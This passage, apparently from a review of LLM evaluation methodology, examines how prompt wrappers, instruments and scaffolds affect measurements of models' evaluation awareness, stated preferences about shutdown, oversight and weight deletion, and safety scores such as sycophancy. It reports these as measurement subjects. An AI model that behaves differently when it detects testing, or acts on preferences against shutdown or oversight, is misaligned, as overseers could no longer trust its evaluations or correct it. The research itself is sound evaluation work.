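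The wrappers also have to differ enough from each other. Noël's 36 wrappers reuse the same twelve openings, and averaging over all of them gives a reliability of only 0.257. Calculating reliability as if they were 36 unrelated prompts gives more than twice that figure.

The choice of wrapper determined whether larger models seemed to distinguish tests better. With the same evaluation opening and three different deployment openings, the correlations between score and the logarithm of model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both fall within Noël's range. Noël also split the items in half and fitted the trend for each wrapper on both halves. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.874, after adjusting for the smaller number of items, so the differences between wrappers aren't sampling noise from the items.

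The exact coefficients are very uncertain because they come from only four models. Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, and reliability with one wrapper ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three series. For OLMo-2, about ten wrappers would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80. These results are strong evidence against relying on one wrapper, but they don't settle how many are needed.

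Averaging over wrappers also doesn't show that the score measures awareness of being tested. Even a perfectly reliable score could be measuring the style of the text. A simple classifier based on word counts separated the "testing" texts from the "deployment" texts almost perfectly, because most of the "testing" texts are multiple-choice questions. When Noël randomly flipped the labels used to build one published study's directions, the new directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

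### Preferences and safety scores

#### Do models have stable preferences?

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing memory between conversations. Each model faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each:

- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own choice
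- two tasks in which the model collects points until an attached cost becomes too high, one with costs in numbers and one with costs in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth another

The variance analysis covers five models because the other three, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too many unusable answers. Hung first put the scores for each model and instrument on a common scale, which removes the main effects of model and instrument.

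| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Model-by-outcome | 2.7% |
| Instrument-by-outcome | 29.7% |
| Model-by-instrument-by-outcome | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 31.1% |

A model's own preferences split into a model-by-outcome component, which stays the same across instruments, and a three-way component, which changes with the instrument. In Hung's main result, the three-way component makes up 87.6% of the two combined. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation gave less than 36.5% in 95% of cases. The figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when one instrument, one model or a group of four outcomes was left out. This range shows that no single model or instrument produced the result, but it isn't a confidence interval.

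The 87.6% covers only the differences between models. If all five models dislike the same outcome under every instrument, that preference is stable, but it counts towards the outcome component. When this shared part is included, about 30% of the variance in a model's ratings carries over between instruments (20.6/68.9, excluding differences between runs). That is still low, but it is more than the 87.6% alone suggests.

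The reliability of a model's distinctive preferences was 0.051 with one instrument and one run, and 0.348 with all five instruments and five runs. Doubling the runs would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

That estimate assumes new instruments would be as varied as the existing five, but some of the five are nearly duplicates. The average profiles from the choice task and the self-prediction task correlated at 0.99, and those from the two point-collecting tasks correlated at 0.86. The choice task's profile correlated with those of the point-collecting tasks at only 0.01 and −0.29. Thirty-eight variations on one of these tasks would therefore give similar results without showing that the preference exists outside that type of task.

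Reliability also varied greatly between outcomes. Only human oversight had a reliability above 0.80, at 0.894. For weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing interaction and keeping memories, Hung couldn't detect any stable difference between models. This doesn't mean the models are indifferent to those outcomes, since they may all have similar preferences.

#### Do safety scores survive a change of scaffold?

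A scaffold is software that calls a model one or more times to complete a task, for example by asking it to criticise its own draft. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models available in February 2026, directly and through three scaffolds. The four benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether the model refuses the right requests. The analysis covered 60,112 responses, each scored as safe or unsafe.

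The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, and the model-by-benchmark interaction explained 1.9%. The model and the scaffold-by-benchmark interaction explained 1.5% each, and the scaffold and the model-by-scaffold interaction explained 0.5% each. Most of the rest was variation between individual responses from the same model, in the same scaffold, on the same benchmark.

Small shares can again hide large effects. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into subtasks, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the results. It changed the sycophancy score by only 0.4 points on average, but on the same items, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

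Part of the reason may be that map-reduce changes the question. In the samples Gringras checked, the subtask calls almost never received the answer options, although the final call did. A separate experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions. On its three safety benchmarks, scores were about 5 to 20 points higher with open-ended questions. The top model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice version to Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers by extracting a letter and open-ended answers with an LLM judge, so these gaps combine changes in the model's answers with changes in scoring.

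For the five models with complete data, the reliability of an overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. This interval is too wide to tell whether the overall score is useless or quite good. Most of the relevant variance came from the model-by-benchmark interaction, so adding scaffolds alone would help little. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected reliability is 0.51.

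This low figure isn't strong evidence that the models are unstable, because safety may not be a single trait. A model can consistently resist flattery and also consistently refuse too many harmless requests, so its rank will depend on which behavior the benchmark measures.

### Do the remedies steady the model or the measurement?

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared several methods for reducing sensitivity to prompt format, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each method, it compared the spread in accuracy across ten formats with the spread under ordinary prompting with two worked examples.

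| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | subtracts each answer's average log-probability over a batch of items | 6 of 8 | higher |
| Template Ensembles | averages the answer probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 | lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | trains a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1 of 8 | much higher |

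#### Batch Calibration

Batch Calibration corrects a model's output without changing the model. With two possible answers, it subtracts the average log-odds under a template from the log-odds for each item. If a template adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every item, the average also rises by 1.5, so the subtraction removes the template's effect. If the template adds 3 on half the items and nothing on the rest, calibration still subtracts 1.5 from every item, leaving errors of +1.5 and −1.5. Batch Calibration therefore removes the template's main effect in log-odds but not its interaction with the items. Its success on six models suggests that a good part of their format sensitivity was a general shift towards certain answers.

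Batch Calibration's main weakness is that subtracting the batch average pushes the predictions towards an equal number of each answer, which is wrong if 90% of the correct answers are "yes". When Seleznyov and colleagues made the tasks this unbalanced, its performance fell more than any other method's.

#### Ensembles and fine-tuning

A template ensemble gives steadier answers, but each call to the model is as sensitive as before, and the computation required grows with the number of templates. One poor template can also pull down the average, which is why accuracy fell. Majority voting is less vulnerable to this and doesn't require access to probabilities. On ten of the tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, two of the larger models available in 2025.

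Fine-tuning is the only method in the table that changes the model itself, so it is the only one that could make the model more stable. It improved accuracy but mostly failed to reduce the spread. A version that also penalised the model for changing its answer when the same question was formatted differently did worse on both measures. The training set and models were small, so larger-scale training might still work.

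Measured sensitivity also depended on how answers were scored. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points when the generated text had to match the correct answer exactly. It fell to about 1.5 points when the option the model rated most probable was taken as its answer, and accuracy rose from 55% to 66%. This supports Hua and colleagues' argument that strict matching exaggerates sensitivity, though they also distrusted option probabilities.

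#### Instance-level randomisation

Benchmarks normally use one template and one set of worked examples for every item. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a new template, task description, set of examples and style of option labels for each item, then averaging over several such runs. The paper attributes the benefit to lower covariance between the items' errors. If all items share a template that happens to suit a model, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so adding items doesn't cancel them. Giving each item its own template removes most of these shared errors.

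In the earlier example of a 10-point gap between two instructions, using one instruction for all 1,000 items gave an error of about 5 points. If each item gets one of the two instructions at random, the combined error from the main effect and the interaction is only about 0.5 points (the square root of 0.025/1,000). Adding items reduces the error in this design because each new item gets its own random draw of the instruction. But if the pool contains only two instructions, the result approaches the average for those two, which may not represent other instructions.

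According to Li and colleagues, the method achieves the same variance as earlier approaches with less than half the computation. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth among seven models on the HellaSwag benchmark as the settings changed. Changing only the worked examples moved GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's scores by as much as 12 points. They call the gaps between the best and worst runs statistically significant, but comparing the two most extreme of eight runs makes a significant difference more likely by chance, and two of the three test sets had only 100 items.

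Instance-level randomisation makes the measurement more stable, but the model remains as sensitive to the prompt as before. Users who always use the same template still get that template's errors. The same is true of averaging over templates when researchers use it only to report a score.

### Two readings of the same sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity can be interpreted as noise that wording adds to a model's stable competence, and that averages out. Strong sensitivity can also be interpreted as a sign that the model lacks a stable competence and that its success depends on features of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

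Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, state the noise reading as an equation:

result = true score + effect of phrasing + random error

They assume that the effect of phrasing averages to zero over all natural rewordings of a question. If a benchmark has only one wording per question, its results can't separate the true score from the phrasing effect, because raising the first by 5 points and lowering the second by 5 would leave the results unchanged. Averaging over many rewordings separates them. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, and in 38 of the 56 combinations the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings. The difference reached 15 points, and its direction varied between models.

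The assumption in this framework is close to a definition. Even a model that guesses has an average over rewordings, so having one isn't evidence of competence. The average also depends on which rewordings count as natural. To choose between the two readings, we need predictions that could turn out false.

If prompt sensitivity is noise around a stable competence, a model's average scores on two separate sets of prompts should agree, and model rankings should settle after a moderate number of prompts. Without a stable competence, different kinds of prompt should keep giving different results, even after averaging within each kind.

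The results for questions with one correct answer mostly fit the view that prompt sensitivity is noise. Average accuracy hardly changed across templates once Hua and colleagues used an LLM judge, and prompt wording explained under 1% of the variance in Messing's MMLU experiment. The success of Batch Calibration, which corrects a shift shared by every item, also fits this view, because such a shift doesn't affect how well the model tells the items apart.

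For preferences, the second reading fits better. Hung's choice task and point-collecting tasks gave unrelated profiles even after averaging over models and runs. Human oversight is an exception, so the answer can differ between outcomes within the same experiment.

Noël's results are harder to classify. The trend for each wrapper was reproducible, which rules out random error as the main cause, but the results could still fit the noise reading, which allows for reproducible phrasing effects that cancel over many prompts. After averaging over all 36 wrappers, the four models' scores differed by 0.023, compared with 0.102 in published figures. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between these models came from the wrapper. It doesn't show that any of them lacks an internal representation of being tested, and Noël makes no claim about that.

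Low reliability also doesn't prove that individual models are erratic. The coefficient compares the differences between models with the error in measuring them, so it can be close to zero if the models are nearly identical. Five models that all answer 90% of questions correctly under every prompt would have a model component of zero.

#### A test for single answers

Majority voting can help distinguish the two readings when each question has a single answer. Suppose two models both average 80% over ten wordings. The first answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly under every wording and fails the other 20. The second answers every question correctly under eight of the ten wordings. Voting across the wordings leaves the first model at 80% but raises the second to 100%, because the second fails only under particular wordings of questions it can usually answer.

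In the experiments by Seleznyov and colleagues, voting over formats raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Either voting left most of these models' errors uncorrected, or it made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Item-level results would show which happened.

#### When a stable answer would be wrong

Both readings concern changes that shouldn't affect the answer, so interactions that a task requires are not defects. Some of the changes in the 2026 experiments are borderline, because they might justify a different answer. Hung's instruments contain different questions about the same outcome, and removing the answer options changes what a model can choose.

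A low spread across prompts is good only if the correct answer is the same for all of them. The smallest model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested gave the true sentiment about equally often under the normal and reversed instructions, but only because it didn't follow the reversed one.
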